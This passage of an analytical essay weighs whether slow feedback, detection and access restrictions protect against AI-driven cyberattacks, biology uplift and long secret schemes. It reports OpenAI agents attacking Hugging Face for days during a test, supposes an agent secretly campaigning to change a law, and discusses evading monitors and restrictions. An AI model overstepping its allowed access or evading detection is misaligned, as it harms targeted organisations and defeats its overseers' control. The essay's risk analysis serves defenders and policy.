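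Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. So very little of the reassurance remains for networks that nobody monitors closely.

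The attacks that the NCSC has seen so far are much simpler. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, attackers have broken into several organisations since September 2026 with autonomous tools that defenders use to test their own security. The attackers rely on speed and old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords. This is closer to repeated sampling than to planning, with the target's login page as the verifier. Even step 1 is therefore too strong, because some cyberattacks can do damage without much of a plan.

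### Laboratory biology

A biology experiment may take days or weeks to give a result. If it fails, the plan may have been wrong, the sample contaminated, or the experimenter's hand unsteady. Testing each explanation often means another long wait, whereas an attacker learns from a failed login that the password is wrong.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues measured how much language models help novices with such work. The 153 participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the internet, the others with the internet alone. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of the others.

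The trial gives no evidence that the models helped people complete the series, but it can't rule out a large effect. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. By the usual statistical standard, numbers this small are consistent with any effect from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The models were also from mid-2025, before the large improvements in planning and cyberattacks, so the result may not apply to newer models.

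The trial is also weak evidence for step 2, because novices who lack practical skill can fail even with a correct plan. If that is mainly why these novices failed, the reassurance still holds for now, but it depends on the difficulty of laboratory work rather than on a limit on what models can plan.

Automation could reduce that difficulty. Zhu and Cai describe systems that connect a model's instructions to laboratory instruments, and a standard, previewed by Anthropic in August 2026, for letting agents find and operate programmable devices from different makers. They conclude that automated laboratories have been shown to be feasible within narrow limits, but not to work reliably unattended. A robot could make up for a beginner's lack of manual skill and work overnight, but it would not make the cells grow faster.

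### Long schemes

Suppose an agent spends two years secretly trying to get a law changed. It can count petition signatures and newspaper articles every week, but these measure attention rather than votes. Both counts could rise even as the campaign alienates the legislators it needs. The agent learns whether the whole plan worked only when the legislators vote, and by then it can't run the campaign differently.

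Secrecy makes such a plan harder still. If the scheme has a 5% chance of exposure each month, it has only a 29% chance of staying hidden for two years. Exposure gives the agent clear feedback, but also warns the people it was trying to deceive. Running ten similar campaigns at once may not help much, because journalists who uncover one will know what to look for in the others. Opponents also adapt, so a lesson from last year's campaign may no longer hold.

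The closest evidence on long schemes probably comes from agents that ran simulated shops, but it is not very close because none of the agents had to hide a purpose from customers. The reassurance is therefore strongest for long schemes, though mostly because nobody has a good way to test such plans. People who attempt these schemes can't test them well either, and some still succeed.

Projects on the same subject can get feedback at different speeds. Fraud is a commercial scheme too, but a fraudster who writes to thousands of people learns within days which messages bring in money. An agent could discard the messages that fail and improve the rest, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Long schemes also contain short tasks. An agent that broke into its opponents' email could see how they were reacting to its campaign, which would tell it far more than petition signatures would.

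### Slow feedback

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Stroebl on the study of imperfect tests, defend a broader form of reassurance in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that many abilities require real-world experience, which builds up slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, can't gather experience by letting cars crash, so they have had to extend driverless service gradually.

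This argument is more robust than the one from planning limits, because even a model that reasoned perfectly from what it knew would need experiments to learn some facts about the world. But part of the delay comes from the care companies take to avoid hurting anyone, and a person who wants to cause harm has less reason to take that care.

Better unaided planning shortens the delay, but only up to a point. Suppose a laboratory project has ten steps, each experiment takes two weeks, and the model has to get one step working before it starts the next:

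| Chance that each experiment works | Average time for ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 weeks |
| 90% | 22 weeks |
| 100% | 20 weeks |

Parallel attempts have a similar effect. If each version of a step has a 50% chance of working, a laboratory that tries five independent versions at once has a 97% chance that at least one works within the first two weeks. But even with perfect planning and unlimited equipment, the project takes 20 weeks unless simulation can replace some of the experiments. Building an accurate enough simulator requires knowledge of the biology, and much of that knowledge comes from experiments.

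Slow feedback offers much less protection against cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took less than a day, and attackers can practise on their own copies of the software a target uses. A lack of real-world experience has not visibly slowed progress either. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted.

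### Detection

Repeated attempts are less useful if a failure can alert somebody. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, and that defenders notice some of the failures and shut the attacker out for good when they do:

| Share of failed attempts that defenders notice | Chance that the attacker ever gets in |
|---|---|
| None | Almost certain, with enough attempts |
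| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 32% |

With good monitoring, the attacker gets little more than the first attempt, so a low success rate again provides some reassurance.

AISI's ranges provide almost no evidence on this point. The models in The Last Ones faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, is more encouraging for defenders. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100% of Irregular's tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although AISI's later result makes this less reassuring.

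A better model needs fewer attempts, so it gives defenders fewer failures to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra never needed a second run at Zero Energy. But each run probably included many failed experiments, and a watchful security team might have caught some of them. Attackers can also experiment on a private copy, where failures won't alert anyone.

Detection protects a single organisation better than it protects a group of them. In the example with 50% detection, an attacker who tries 100 organisations with equally good monitoring will get into about 46, unless the first victims warn the others. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports the NCSC's warning that the volume and duration of automated attacks could overwhelm defenders. A team that has to investigate thousands of harmless failures may miss an important one.

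Detection may also come late when an agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents worked on their attack on Hugging Face for days, even though OpenAI itself was running the test they were taking.

### Restricting access

An agent can get feedback only from systems it can reach. A developer can withhold internet access, limit which commands an agent may run, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Unlike detection, these measures can stop an attack before it begins. AISI stresses that its Zero Energy results don't show how the public versions of the models would perform, because those versions have safeguards.

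Restrictions on what a model can do are a better basis for reassurance than its past failures in Blocksworld, because they don't depend on how well it plans. Even a model that writes an excellent plan can't carry it out without some way to act. But a person can carry out the plan for it, and a very capable model may find a way around a restriction that would have stopped a weaker one. At Zero Energy, the models used a routing mistake that AISI had missed.

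Companies also have a commercial reason to loosen restrictions, since an agent with more access can do more useful work. Zhu and Cai found stronger evidence that agents have gained new ways to act than that anyone can independently verify their actions. They recommend giving an agent more power only when there is evidence that its operators can limit its authority, notice its failures and recover from them.

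Developers can restrict their own models more easily than other developers' models. The NCSC says attackers already use cheap open models or buy access to others through illegal resellers. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can remove its safeguards, give it any tools and run as many copies as they can afford. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 100 attempts at Zero Energy would cost about $16,800.

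Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. If he is right, keeping the strongest models private gives defenders only months to prepare. They can use that time to patch software and take old systems offline, which would also protect them from human attackers.

Restrictions on physical materials and equipment may last longer, because these can't be downloaded. A supplier can ask who is buying and why, however good the buyer's plan is. This gives biology a protection that computer networks mostly lack, but it works only if suppliers check and buyers can't go to one that doesn't.
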